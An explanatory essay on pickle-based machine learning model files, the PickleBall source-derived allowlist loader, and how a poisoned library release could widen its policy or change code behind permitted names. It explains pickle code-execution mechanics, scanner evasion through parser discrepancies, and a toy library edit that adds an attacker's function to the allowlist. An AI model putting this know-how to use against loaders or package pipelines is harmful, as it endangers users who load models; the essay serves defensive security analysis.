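# Compromised machine learning libraries and security policies that trust their source code

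## Model files, software packages and loading policies

Machine learning developers share trained models as files, many of which use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file runs instructions that the file contains, so a malicious file can take control of the computer that opens it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PickleBall, a tool that analyzes the source code of the library that loads the model (reusable code that a program imports, such as PyTorch or Ultralytics). The tool computes a list of the functions and classes that a model file may use, and its loader blocks the rest. If an attacker has put code into the library, the tool may record that code as legitimate.

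Pickle is still used despite safer alternatives such as SafeTensors, which stores only a model's numerical weights. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories that were new between July 2025 and June 2026, or 9.3%. This suggests that new models use pickle much less often than old ones. However, people still download the old ones, and the most popular pickle file in the newer sample, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

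### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a small program. When Python saves an object as a pickle, it writes a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding that object. An interpreter called the pickle machine runs these instructions when the file is loaded. Its main working memory is a stack of values, which each instruction adds to or takes from. The instructions run in order, without branches, as Applegate and Kellas explain in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). When the program halts, the machine returns the value on top of the stack as the finished object.

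Pickle can store a list of numbers using only instructions that push values and collect them. A trained model is an object of a class that some library defines, so its file must also refer to that class. Pickle stores functions and classes by name, as the Python documentation's *pickle* page explains. The file contains the names of the module and the class but none of the code, which comes from the copy of the library on the computer that loads the file.

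Python programmers use the word *callable* for any function or class that a program can call. Qin and colleagues sort the opcodes that matter for security into groups by what they do with callables and other objects:

| Group | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL | Find a callable by its module and name, and put it on the stack |
| Invoke | REDUCE, NEWOBJ | Call a function, or create an object of a class, with arguments from the stack |
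| Alter | SETITEM, APPEND | Change or add to the contents of an existing object |

An attack only needs to import a function and call it. The Python documentation gives a harmless example. The file imports the function that passes commands to the operating system, puts the text "echo hello world" on the stack, and calls the function with that text. Loading the file prints "hello world", but a different text would make the computer run a different command.

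An import alone can run code, because Python executes a module's top-level statements when it first imports the module. For that reason, Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) described GLOBAL as dangerous on its own.

### How a class names the function to call

Honest files need function calls too. Some objects are awkward to rebuild attribute by attribute, and the author of a class can give it a special method, `__reduce__`, to have pickle rebuild its objects some other way. The method usually returns a callable and the arguments for it, optionally followed by further items that restore the object's state. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the method with a class much like this one:

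```python
class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.filename,))
```

When a program saves a `Tensor`, Python runs `__reduce__` and writes the result into the saved file. The result consists of the function name `read_weights` and its argument, a file name. When another program loads the saved file, the pickle machine imports `read_weights` and calls it with that argument.

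`__reduce__` runs on the computer that saves the object. On the computer that loads it, the pickle machine has only the recorded function name and arguments, and it does not check them against the library's `__reduce__` method. An attacker can therefore define a throwaway class whose `__reduce__` returns any function, save one object of that class, and publish the file. The victim does not need the class, since the file contains no reference to it. An attacker can also skip the class and write the opcodes by hand. In both cases, the pickle machine does not require the function to be related to models.

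### Denylists, allowlists and policies computed from source

The pickle machine has no standard for which calls belong in a model file, so defenders supply one with a denylist of forbidden callables or an allowlist of permitted ones.

Model scanners analyse a file before anyone loads it and warn about suspicious content. Applegate and Kellas describe them as the most widely deployed protection for pickle models, and Hugging Face displays scan results on its website. Many scanners use denylists, although Qin and colleagues note that Fickling uses an allowlist and PickleScan combines the two. A denylist catches only the dangerous callables that someone thought to list in advance. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious models, it missed nine, five of them because they used callables that were not on its list.

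Scanners also have to interpret the file exactly as Python will. Pickle has no official specification, only three implementations that ship with Python. Scanners typically build on the one meant for analysis, while loading uses the other two. Applegate and Kellas ran randomly generated pickle programs through all three and found 14 discrepancies, four of which an attacker could use to get past a scanner. Scanners can also raise false alarms. In one test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about a quarter. A callable's name is often poor evidence of an attack, because harmless models can use the same callables.

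Restricted loaders check files during loading, normally against an allowlist. The Python documentation shows how to build one. Python calls a method named `find_class` whenever a file requests a class or function, and a programmer can replace this method with one that raises an error for any name not on a list. The sample list has five harmless built-in classes. Such a loader stops even unforeseen attacks if they need a callable that is not on the list, but it also rejects legitimate models that need one. PyTorch's weights-only loader has the same weakness, because its single default list is too short for many models from other libraries.

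The right allowlist depends on the library, and someone has to work out what goes on it. Kellas and colleagues describe doing this by hand for a model from the flair library that finds names in English text and has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged some of the model's imports as suspicious. To confirm that the model was harmless, the researchers went through its operations, then read flair's source code to check that a flair model would be expected to contain them. They point out that few users could do this for every model.

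A policy generator automates the reading of source code. PickleBall's generator takes a library's code and the definition of a model class, and produces a list of callables that a model file may import and a smaller list of those it may invoke. The result is a source-derived policy, meaning a list of permitted operations produced by analysing the source code of a library or tool. Both the researchers' reading of flair and the program's rely on the premise that the library's developers intended everything in the source code to be there.

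### From the source repository to the user's computer

That premise has to hold through several steps between the source code and the user's machine. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes the usual route. Developers keep the source code in a repository, typically on a site such as GitHub, and tag the version they want to release. A build tool turns that version into one or more package files. A person or an automated workflow uploads these to a registry, which for Python is usually the Python Package Index (PyPI). The user then runs an installer, normally pip, which downloads a package file and installs its contents.

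Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, which hosts nearly 640,000 packages according to *CHASE* (2026), a study of malicious packages on the registry.

Python packages come as wheels or source distributions. A wheel contains the files that pip has to copy into place. A source distribution contains source code, and pip must first build a wheel from it with the build tool the package specifies. Installing from a source distribution can therefore run code that the package's author chose, before the user has imported anything. Pip prefers wheels and falls back on a source distribution when it finds no suitable wheel. Each wheel lists its files, with a hash (a kind of fingerprint) for each. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, the list is for checking the integrity of the download. It offers little protection against someone who tampers with the build, because the build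 generates the list.

Most libraries depend on other libraries. If a program needs flair and flair needs PyTorch, PyTorch is a dependency of the program even if the programmer never mentions it, and pip installs it automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) compares when a dependency's code can run in seven programming ecosystems. In Python, it can run during installation from a source distribution, when a program imports the library, or later, when the program calls a common function or creates an object of a popular class. Users can make pip reject source distributions, which stops the code from running during installation but not when the program imports or uses the library.

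An attacker can join this route at almost any point. The working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a specification for securing the software supply chain, goes through the route stage by stage. Applied to a Python library, its main threats look like this:

| Stage | What normally happens | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They write the library | Turn malicious after earning a good reputation |
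| Repository | Developers review and accept changes | Push a change without review, or move a release tag to another version |
| Build | A workflow turns the tagged version into package files | Build from an unofficial copy, or plant a file in a cache that a later build uses |
| Upload | The workflow or a developer sends the files to PyPI | Upload a file made elsewhere |
| Registry | PyPI stores and delivers the files | Replace a file on the registry or in transit |
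| Selection | A user asks pip for a package by name | Register a name that looks similar |
| Dependencies | Each has passed through all the stages above | Attack any stage of any dependency |

The draft describes upload as the most direct threat because it is the easiest to carry out. Attestations, which are signed statements about a package file's origin, are meant to expose some of these attacks.

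The effect of a compromise on a generated policy depends on whether the attacker gets in before or after the build. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* distinguishes source integrity, which holds when the source code reflects what its producer intended, from build integrity, which holds when the package is built from the correct, unmodified sources as the producer specified. If only build integrity fails, the public repository stays clean while users install altered code. A policy generator that reads the repository will then base its policy on the clean code instead of the code users installed, while one that reads the package file will analyse the attacker's version.

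### The trusted base and two attackers

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. A somewhat wider definition is more useful for a tool like PickleBall. Its trusted base consists of every part that must behave correctly for its guarantee to hold, whether or not anyone designed that part as protection.

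Kellas and colleagues guarantee that their loader will raise an error when a model file invokes a callable that the model does not need, provided that the analysis has correct information about the library's code. The trusted base includes the Python interpreter, the loader and the analysis software. The library provides no protection but must also be trusted, because its source code determines the policy before loading and the pickle machine calls some of its functions during loading. Its dependencies must be trusted for the same reasons. In their experiments, the researchers copied the code of relevant dependencies into the analysis by hand, and they prepared policies in advance for frequently used ones such as PyTorch.

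When the library is part of the trusted base, it helps to distinguish two attackers. The model-file attacker publishes a malicious model and waits for someone to load it. This attacker can put any names and arguments into the file, but the callables must already exist on the victim's computer. That requirement hardly limits the attacker if the loader is unrestricted, because Python includes functions that execute any text as code. A good allowlist blocks those functions. PickleBall is designed to stop this attacker, and its threat model covers changes to the pickle program inside a model file.

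The library attacker gets code into a release that people install. *CHASE* recounts how, in December 2024, someone exploited a weakness in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated workflows, to put a cryptocurrency miner into the official Ultralytics package. Ultralytics is also one of the 16 libraries for which Kellas and colleagues generated policies. This kind of attacker does not need model files, because the code can run as soon as a program imports the library. The code has all the rights of that program, and restrictions on the pickle machine do not affect it.

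Kellas and colleagues exclude changes to the library's code from their threat model. This is defensible for a tool that checks model files, because no model loader can protect a user who installs a malicious library. But PickleBall uses the library's source code to work out what a model file is allowed to do, so an attacker who edits that code can influence what an attacker who supplies a model file is allowed to do.

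## How a policy is computed from library source, and what altered source does to it

PickleBall's policy generator uses the definition of a model's class to estimate what a benign model file will contain. The program that created and saved the model would show exactly which objects went into the file, but Kellas and colleagues point out that developers usually do not publish that program with the model. The library is available, however, and a model intended for other people to use has to fit the interface that the library defines for its class.

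They reason that such a file needs callables only to create objects and set their attributes. A callable that does not help with either task should not appear in the file, and the code that attackers add to model files normally helps with neither.

### From a class definition to two lists

The generator's two lists are the *allowed imports* and the *allowed invocations*. Every allowed invocation is also an allowed import, because a file has to import a callable before calling it. If a class is only an allowed import, the file may still create an object of that class through the class's `__new__` method, which allocates new objects, and then set the object's attributes.

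To find the entries, the generator keeps a queue of classes to examine. In outline, it works like this:

```
put the model class in the queue
while the queue contains a class:
    take out the next class, C
    if C has a __reduce__ method:
        add the callable that the method returns to both lists
        put the classes of its arguments, and of any extra
            state it restores, in the queue
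    otherwise:
        add C to the allowed imports
        put all subclasses of C in the queue
        put the classes of all of C's attributes in the queue
```

Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process ends even if two classes refer to each other.

When a class has a `__reduce__` method, loading a benign file calls the function that the method returned, so the policy has to permit that call. The policy has no entry for the class, because the file does not refer to it. The function's arguments may be objects of other library classes, which the file has to rebuild first, and the generator examines those classes in turn.

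If a class has no `__reduce__` method, the file names the class, and the loader creates an object of that class and restores its attributes one by one. The policy then has to permit the class and everything its attributes require, including inherited attributes. It also permits subclasses, because an attribute that the source declares as a `Layer` may hold any specialised kind of layer, and the declaration does not show which kind a particular model uses. Permitting every subclass avoids rejecting legitimate models, but it also allows many classes that most models never use.

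The generator works on an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the library's code with a node for each class, function, assignment and so on. A program analysis framework called Joern builds this tree and labels variables with the types it can infer. The generator needs these labels to find the classes of attributes and of the arguments that a `__reduce__` method returns.

Such labels are hard to get right in Python because one variable can hold values of different types at different times, and a program can add attributes to an object after creating it. The policy permits callables that no model needs if Joern infers too many possible types, and omits callables that benign models need if it infers too few.

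The import lists are long, with at least 767 entries for each of the 16 libraries. The policy for Ultralytics permits 1,816 imports, while the Ultralytics models that Kellas and colleagues collected used 63 in total. The invocation lists have only 61 to 64 entries each. The researchers rely on these shorter lists to limit the damage from imprecise analysis, since a file can call only the callables on them.

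### Checking names during loading

PickleBall's loader is a modified copy of Python's pickle module, and programs use it like the original. When a model file tries to import a callable, the loader looks for its name among the allowed imports. When the file tries to call something with the REDUCE opcode, the loader checks the allowed invocations instead. Kellas and colleagues also removed two older opcodes for creating objects and pickle's extension codes, which let a file refer to a callable by number instead of by name.

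The loader stops files from changing the two attributes where Python stores a callable's name and module. Otherwise, a file could easily defeat a name-based check by importing a class it is allowed to import but not invoke, then giving that class the name of an allowed invocation.

The loader replaces a forbidden import with a stub and lets loading continue. The stub is a dummy object that records the callable's name and raises a security error as soon as anything calls or accesses it. The researchers call this lazy enforcement and introduced it because the analysis misses some harmless callables. For example, some libraries let users attach details of the training run to a finished model, such as the optimizer's settings, that don't appear in the class definition. The policy missed callables of this kind in 12 flair models, but all 12 still loaded because nothing used the stubs.

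Stubs also block delayed attacks. A malicious file might replace one of the model's methods with a forbidden function so that the user's program calls it later. Because the replacement is only a stub, that call also raises an error.

Because the loader compares only names, it sometimes rejects benign files. Some YOLOv5 models would not load because the policy contained `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the files referred to the same class as `models.common.Conv`.

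### The guarantee and its condition

Kellas and colleagues guarantee that PickleBall will block calls a model does not need and load any object that keeps to the attributes and types in the class definition, provided the generator has a correct syntax tree with type information for the model's class.

The guarantee covers both the generator and the loader. If the tree is correct, the generator's lists include everything that a saved object of the class can require, unless a program has given the object attributes of types outside its definition. The loader blocks every call to a callable outside the allowed invocations and creates a stub for every import outside the allowed imports, regardless of how the lists were produced.

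The researchers acknowledge that the condition does not fully hold in practice, because no static analysis of Python recovers all types correctly. They also note that the guarantee does not prevent an attack in which a file could do harm by calling permitted functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. They compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker builds a harmful program out of functions already on the victim's computer. They knew of no such attack on a policy like theirs and left the question to future research.

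In the algorithm, a model "needs" a callable if the source code implies that rebuilding some object of the model's class may involve that callable. This technical meaning is far from the everyday one.

### The algorithm on a toy library

The earlier example of a `Tensor` class with a `__reduce__` method is based on a toy library by Kellas and colleagues, which also has a `Model` class. Without its methods for saving and loading files, the library looks roughly like this:

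```python
def read_weights_to_tensor(filename: str) -> Tensor:
    ...  # read the file and return a Tensor

class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights_to_tensor, (self.filename,))

class Model:
    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

A user wants a policy for `Model`, so the queue starts with that class. The generator then takes two steps:

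| Class examined | Has `__reduce__`? | Added to the lists | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No | `Model` to the allowed imports | `Tensor`, the class of the attribute `weights` |
| `Tensor` | Yes | `read_weights_to_tensor` to both lists | Nothing |

The only argument of `read_weights_to_tensor` is a file name. Pickle has its own opcodes for building strings, so a model file does not have to import anything for it. The queue is now empty, and the policy is complete:

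- Allowed imports: `Model`, `read_weights_to_tensor`
- Allowed invocations: `read_weights_to_tensor`

A benign model file complies with this policy. It imports `Model` and creates an instance, then imports `read_weights_to_tensor`, calls it with a file name, and stores the resulting tensor in the `weights` attribute. Every model contains a tensor, but `Tensor` is on neither list because the file gets its tensor from the function.

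Suppose a malicious file imports Python's function for running operating system commands. The loader gives it a stub instead, and calling the stub raises an error. The attacker can use only `Model` objects and `read_weights_to_tensor`, which can only read weights.

### The same library with one class added

Next, suppose someone gets the following code into the library. The function `say_hello` only prints text, but it stands in for whatever function an attacker would want model files to be able to call.

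```python
def say_hello(text: str):
    print(text)

class GreetingModel(Model):
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (say_hello, ("hello",))
```

The rest of the library stays as it was, and the user again asks for a policy for `Model`. This time the generator takes three steps:

| Class examined | Has `__reduce__`? | Added to the lists | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No | `Model` to the allowed imports | `GreetingModel`, a subclass, and `Tensor` |
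| `GreetingModel` | Yes | `say_hello` to both lists | Nothing |
| `Tensor` | Yes | `read_weights_to_tensor` to both lists | Nothing |

The new policy has one more entry in each list:

- Allowed imports: `Model`, `read_weights_to_tensor`, `say_hello`
- Allowed invocations: `read_weights_to_tensor`, `say_hello`

The loader now allows a model file to call `say_hello`, even if the file doesn't contain a `GreetingModel`, because the policy doesn't record why `say_hello` is on the list. The file could also make the function print any text, even though the class always passes "hello" in the source code, because the lists contain only names and not arguments.

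The generator included the function because the algorithm has no step for judging a class. It does not check whether any program creates `GreetingModel` objects, or whether printing a greeting is a sensible way to rebuild a model. Such checks would be difficult to design because libraries contain many classes that only some users need, and `__reduce__` exists so that developers can rebuild objects in unusual ways.

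Altered source does not always change the policy. `GreetingModel` entered the queue because it is a subclass of `Model`. Without a direct or indirect connection to `Model`, the generator would never have examined it. Each policy also applies to a single model class, so a library with several unrelated model classes has a separate policy for each, and an added class affects only the policies whose queues it reaches.

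### Why the guarantee still holds

The guarantee still holds for the altered library. It depends on a correct syntax tree with type information, and the altered library's tree is correct. The tree contains `GreetingModel` because the library does. Rebuilding an object of that class requires a call to `say_hello`, so models need that function in the technical sense. The loader still blocks every callable outside the list.

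Let V(S) be the set of allowed invocations that the generator computes from source code S. The loader ensures that a model file calls only members of this set. For the original toy library S, V(S) contains only `read_weights_to_tensor`. For the altered library S′, V(S′) also contains `say_hello`. Users want model files to call only what the honest developers intended, which is V(S), but the generator received S′, so the loader enforces V(S′). The guarantee covers only the step from source code to permitted calls, and the attack altered the source code before that step.

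For this reason, better program analysis would not solve the problem. Better type information would remove an unwanted function that is on the list because the analysis was imprecise, but even perfect type information would keep one that is there because the library was altered, since an analysis that overlooked `GreetingModel` would be wrong.

Kellas and colleagues expected malicious code to stand out because it has no role in building the model's objects. The attack undermines that reasoning, because someone who can edit the library can give malicious code such a role. It does not contradict any of their claims, though, since their threat model excludes changes to the library.

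### Three effects of a compromised library

`GreetingModel` is an example of a widened list. The added entry has no effect unless someone also supplies a model file that calls the newly permitted function, and benign model files still load as before. The widening is visible in the new policy, which contains a name that the old one did not.

An attacker can instead keep a permitted name and change the code behind it. Consider the original toy library, without `GreetingModel`, after this edit:

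```python
def read_weights_to_tensor(filename: str) -> Tensor:
    print("hello")
    ...  # read the file and return a Tensor, as before
```

The same two steps produce the same lists as for the unaltered library, because the generator uses the name of the callable that `__reduce__` returns and the types of its arguments, and the edit changed neither. The model files do not change either, because they contain the function's name but not its code. When a file refers to `read_weights_to_tensor`, the loader finds the name on both lists and calls whatever function has that name in the installed library. The loader checks names rather than code, which is also why it rejected the YOLOv5 models, where familiar code had an unfamiliar name.

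A changed function affects more model loads than a widened list, because it does not require a malicious model file. Loading any benign model that contains a tensor calls `read_weights_to_tensor`, so the added line runs each time.

The same can happen with classes that a file may import but not call. Creating an object runs the class's `__new__` method. Qin and colleagues note that the opcode that fills in an object's state can also run the class's `__setstate__` method, which some classes define to restore their attributes. These methods also come from the installed library, so an attacker who alters `Model` can change what happens during loading without adding a name to either list.

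A more sophisticated inspection of the model file would not reveal the change. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, checks the context of a callable as well as its name. Without making the call, it examines the arguments that the file passes and what the file does with the result. But a benign file calls `read_weights_to_tensor` with the same file name before and after the edit, so the context is the same too. Qin and colleagues therefore assume that the machine learning framework on the user's computer is uncompromised.

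Generating the policy from a clean repository does not help either. Kellas and colleagues ran their generator on particular commits (saved versions) from the libraries' public repositories. If an attacker alters only the package file, a policy generated this way will contain no added names, but the loader will still run the attacker's version of `read_weights_to_tensor`.

Finally, a compromised library can interfere with the enforcement itself, because its code runs in the same Python program as PickleBall's loader.

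*AgentBound* (2025) can reduce that last exposure, though it still depends on source code. It is a security framework for the servers through which AI agents use tools such as file access and web search. A generator based on a language model reads a server's source code and documentation and drafts a list of the capabilities the server needs. The server's developers can correct this list and are meant to distribute it with the server. The server runs inside an isolated container, which enforces the list from outside. Altered source code could still lead to a longer list, but the server's code would not share a process with the mechanism that restricts it.

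### Dependencies in the analysis

The toy library defines everything it uses, but many real model classes inherit from `torch.nn.Module`, PyTorch's base class for neural networks. A model's attributes include the ones it inherits, so the generator has to follow the inheritance, and for that it needs information about the other library's classes.

Once Kellas and colleagues had copied a dependency's code into the analysis, the algorithm treated it exactly like the library's own. Suppose `Model` inherited from `BaseModel`, a class in a separate package, and someone gave `BaseModel` a new attribute whose class had a `__reduce__` method that returned `say_hello`. `Model` would inherit the attribute, so the attribute's class would enter the queue and `say_hello` would end up on both lists. A careful reader of the toy library's own source code would find nothing wrong, because the change would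 be in a package with its own developers, repository and release process.

The researchers also edited the source of five of the 16 libraries before analysis, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because Joern cannot parse some recent Python features and ignores type information in comments. For example, they removed unsupported syntax and copied type information from comments into a form that Joern could read. These edits are harmless, but they can affect the resulting policy, so a user who relies on the policy also relies on whoever prepared the source.

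### Stored policies for common classes

The policy for a class that contains objects of other classes can include the policies for those classes. Kellas and colleagues could therefore prepare some policies in advance, and they saved them in a "class cache" that covers some common classes from PyTorch and Python's standard library. When the generator encounters one of these classes, it uses the stored entries, so it often does not have to analyse PyTorch again for each library that uses it.

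Much of PyTorch is written in C, and Joern cannot identify the attributes of classes implemented in C. For PyTorch's neural network classes, the researchers therefore supplemented the analysis with the allowlist from PyTorch's own weights-only loader. The list includes `torch.nn.Parameter`, which holds trainable weights, and `collections.OrderedDict`, a standard Python container. PyTorch's developers chose these entries, so part of a PickleBall policy comes from their judgement rather than from PickleBall's analysis.

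The shared material may make up a large part of each policy. The policies for 14 of the 16 libraries each permit exactly 61 invocations, although the libraries handle tasks as different as transcribing speech and detecting objects in images. The other two policies, for flair and PyAnnote, permit 62 and 64. Such different libraries are unlikely to arrive at the same number independently, so the most likely explanation is that nearly all of the entries come from the shared material and most libraries add none of their own. If so, which functions a model file may call depends at least as much on the stored lists as on the library the user has chosen to trust.

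When a library's policy is stored, the effect of a compromise depends on which version the policy was computed from. A later attack on PyTorch cannot widen a stored policy computed from a clean version, at least until someone recomputes it. If the policy was computed from a poisoned release, the unwanted entry spreads to the policy of every library that draws on it. In both cases, the policy still allows a function whose code has changed, because its name stays the same.

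Other tools divide the trust differently:

- DITTO reads the weights-only allowlist from the copy of PyTorch on the user's computer, so the exact list depends on the installed version. According to Qin and colleagues, the scanner uses the list to decide which imports require closer analysis. This keeps the list up to date automatically, but if someone had compromised that copy of PyTorch, the attacker could also influence which imports the scanner examines.
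- PyTorch lets users extend the allowlist of the weights-only loader themselves. It identifies each callable by its full path, and PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) advises users to add functions and classes only if they trust them. As with PickleBall, the decision attaches to a name, and the code behind the name can change with the next update.
- Fickling has an allowlist that its developers maintain. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the company will keep expanding the list, and users can customise it when they are sure that a rejected file is safe. A poisoned release of a machine learning library would not add names to this list by itself, although someone has to keep the list current by hand.

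To spare users that work, Kellas and colleagues propose that a library's maintainers generate its policy as part of the release process and distribute it with the library. The generator took between 9 and 30 seconds for each of the 16 libraries, so running it for every release would take little time. If a release were built from altered source, however, its policy would be computed from that same source. Users who generated the policy themselves from that source would get the same lists.

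## The case for trusting the library

A poisoned release can widen PickleBall's policies, but there are good reasons to treat the library as trusted, as Kellas and colleagues explicitly do. Their threat model excludes changes to the library's code. It also excludes changes to a model's weights, which can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs. Finally, it excludes pickle programs that only crash or stall the loader, because the researchers consider these attacks weaker.

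The PickleBall paper offers little argument for trusting the library. It describes other attacks on the machine learning supply chain as "orthogonal" and suggests that users handle them with additional layers of defence. It does not discuss what a compromised library would do to a generated policy. A defender of PickleBall can make a fuller case.

### Reasons to stop at the library

Every security check relies on something that it does not check. If a user runs another tool to inspect the library's source code before PickleBall reads it, the user has to trust that tool and the people who wrote it. Yet another tool could inspect that one, but the user has to stop somewhere. The library is a reasonable place to stop because the user cannot do without it. Anyone who wants to use a flair model, for example, has to run flair. PickleBall therefore doesn't require users to trust any library that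 they were not already going to run.

An attacker who controls the library also seems to have little use for a wider policy. Code in a library already has the same rights as the program that imports it, so the attacker could steal passwords directly, without waiting for the victim to load a malicious model. If so, removing the extra entry from the policy would not help the victim, because the compromised library is a much worse problem. This is probably the best argument for leaving the library out of the threat model, but it assumes that the attacker's code runs wherever someone uses the policy.

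Malicious model files are also a threat, so a defence against them is useful even if it does nothing about compromised libraries. Kellas and colleagues cite reports of pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can send commands to the victim's computer. One study they cite found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year.

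It is less clear how often users encounter such files. Qin and colleagues manually inspected 706 pickle files from popular new repositories and found no malicious ones. These included all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of which were ordinary Ultralytics models. However, every repository in the study had more than 1,000 monthly downloads, so the result is little evidence about obscure uploads.

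Trusting libraries also leaves users with fewer decisions to make. Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models that relied on just 16 libraries. Users can more easily assess 16 projects with public source code than 252 files from Hugging Face. But relying on so few libraries makes each one a more attractive target. The test models for one library, sentence-transformers, had 204 million downloads in March 2025.

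### An old assumption

Security researchers assumed honest source code long before PickleBall. In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), David Wagner and Drew Dean used a program's source code to work out which system calls it could make. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. A monitor then watched the running program and raised an alarm if its calls did not fit the source. This can catch an attacker who exploits a bug, such as a buffer overflow, to make an honest program do something its author never wrote, but not an author who writes the harmful call into the program, because that call fits the source.

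More recent work on deserialization, the process of rebuilding objects from saved data, makes the same division between honest code and hostile input. Kellas and colleagues compare PickleBall with two systems from 2024 that analyse programs to restrict what incoming data can do. Quack protects PHP programs, and everyone on its team later worked on PickleBall. The other system, by Zhang and colleagues, protects Java programs.

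Misplaced trust is more dangerous in Python than in PHP or Java because, as Kellas and colleagues point out, a pickle file can call functions directly, while saved data in the other two languages cannot.

The convention shows that the assumption is normal, and the argument about trusted bases shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but neither shows that the policy should be based on the library's code. People who use a model already have to trust the library to do its own job safely. Using the same code to determine which functions a stranger's file may call requires more trust, which some other loaders avoid. Whether that extra trust is worthwhile depends on how much better PickleBall works than those loaders.

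### What PickleBall gains from the library

Kellas and colleagues reviewed 400 popular pickle models on Hugging Face to find suitable libraries. They kept libraries that defined their own model classes, then collected models that people used with those libraries. For the malicious samples, they took 82 files that two earlier scanning projects had identified and built two more to evade scanners.

The researchers wrote a small program for each library that loaded a model and used it for one task. With a harmless model, PickleBall passed if the model loaded without an error and gave the same result as it did with ordinary pickle. With a malicious file, PickleBall passed if it raised a security error before the harmful code could run.

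They compared PickleBall with PyTorch's weights-only loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer. ModelTracer loads the file and watches which system calls it makes.

| Tool | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |
| Weights-only loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

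ModelTracer missed 40 malicious files because it raises an alarm for only four system calls, which start programs, open network connections or change file permissions. It therefore misses attacks that only read or write files. ModelScan missed five files that got past its denylist, three that fetched their harmful code during loading, and one that placed its harmful code after an instruction at which the scanner stopped reading.

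PickleBall's perfect score is good evidence that it stops the attacks people were using at the time. The malicious files called functions such as `eval`, which runs text as Python code, and none of the 16 policies allowed those functions. But nobody had designed these files to get around PickleBall, and an attacker trying to do so would look for harmful uses of the functions it allows. The policies also came from library code the researchers assumed was clean, so the score is not evidence about policies made from altered source code.

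One of the 84 files may not be malicious. Qin and colleagues examined it, ran it in an isolated environment and found it harmless. If they are right, PickleBall caught 83 malicious files and wrongly blocked one more harmless file, which hardly changes the comparison.

PickleBall accepted 44 more harmless models than the weights-only loader, and the whole advantage came from four libraries:

| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
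|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Ultralytics (YOLOv11) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 | 157 | 157 | 155 |

Users of the other 12 libraries would have gained nothing from a generated policy because PyTorch's fixed list was already enough, and two of their models worked only with the weights-only loader. For flair users, in contrast, a policy generated from the library's source made nearly every model usable without giving up protection. The case for trusting the library to determine the policy is therefore much stronger for some libraries than for others.

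### Why some harmless models failed

PickleBall failed on 51 harmless models, 44 of them from YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. Kellas and colleagues attribute these failures to inconsistent names, as in the example where a file and its policy used different names for the same class. If so, the problem is fairly superficial, and better handling of names could fix it.

Qin and colleagues' explanation for the newer YOLO models is that they use unusual and potentially harmful callables, such as Python's built-in function `getattr`, to rebuild some of their parts. `getattr` takes an object and a name, and returns whatever the object stores under that name. Attackers can use it to reach functions that a policy does not list. If legitimate models need `getattr`, a policy that accepts all of them has to allow a dangerous function even though nobody has tampered with the library.

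The remaining seven failures had several causes:

- One flair model and three PyAnnote models could not load without training details that were missing from the class definition.
- One PyAnnote model used a class from an earlier version of the library. The current version contains only an empty placeholder for it, so the generator did not recognise that old models need it.
- Two models from MeloTTS, a library that turns text into speech, loaded correctly but then opened another pickle file during use. That file called a function outside the policy.

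Most of these failures occur because a class definition can't show everything a saved model may contain. The library is the best public evidence of what a model should contain, but people can save objects that differ from its definitions.

Some models loaded even though PickleBall had replaced parts of them with stubs. The researchers tested these more thoroughly on large collections of text, speech and images. The results matched those from ordinary pickle, and none of the models used a stub.

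### Speed and updates

Enforcing a policy added a median of 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, to loading time. The average increase was 2.62%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured PickleBall against the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the one written in C. Someone who normally uses the C version would probably notice a larger slowdown, though loading is usually a small part of the work people do with a model.

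Trusting the library also makes it easy to keep policies up to date. When developers add a class that models need, a new policy can include it without anyone reviewing the change. Kellas and colleagues observed one such update, to the FlagEmbedding library. The old and new policies shared 90% of their combined entries, and the same test models loaded under both. This is only one update, but it suggests that policies can change even when existing models do not require it. The same automatic process would add an attacker's function after a malicious update.

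### SafeTensors

SafeTensors avoids the policy problem because its files contain no instructions to call anything. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the model's arrays of numbers. The numbers follow. A loader reads them into memory, and the user's program supplies the code for the model's structure. The format therefore needs no list of allowed callables that an attacker could corrupt.

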